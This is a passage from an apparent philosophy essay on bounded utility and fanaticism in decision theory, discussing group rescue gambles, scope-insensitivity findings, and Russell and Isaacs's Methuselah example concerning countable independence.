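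The person also chooses differently for many groups than for one. Offered a choice between saving one person in a group of 100 for certain and an even chance of saving all 100, they take the even chance. But if there are a million such groups and a single coin flip would decide whether everyone is saved, they prefer to save one person from each group. Saving a million lives for certain has utility 0.5, while an even chance of saving 100 million has expected utility 0.495.

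Defenders of bounded utility can answer that intuitions about such large numbers are worthless. In one experiment, one group was willing to pay no more to save 20,000 birds than another was to save 2,000. But the same experiment also undermines the main intuition in favour of a bound, that nobody should give up a lot for a tiny chance of an enormous prize, as Russell and Isaacs argue.

With a low bound, the person ignores most of the people at stake, but raising the bound leads them to accept gambles that will almost certainly save nobody. If we replace the million in the index with a trillion, for example, the person gives up a certain rescue of 1,000 people for a 1 in 400 million chance of saving a trillion. Beckstead and Thomas also find that timid views tend to recommend some long shots.

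Russell and Isaacs end their paper undecided. They are moved by an example from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. For any positive probability, however small, there is some extension of his life long enough that Methuselah prefers that chance of it to a sure dollar. Russell and Isaacs see nothing wrong with his preferences, but they violate countable independence unless some finite lifespan is infinitely better for him than a dollar. He can then be led into the same foreseeable losses as Lin, but only if he has to rank a lottery whose possible lifespans have no upper limit.
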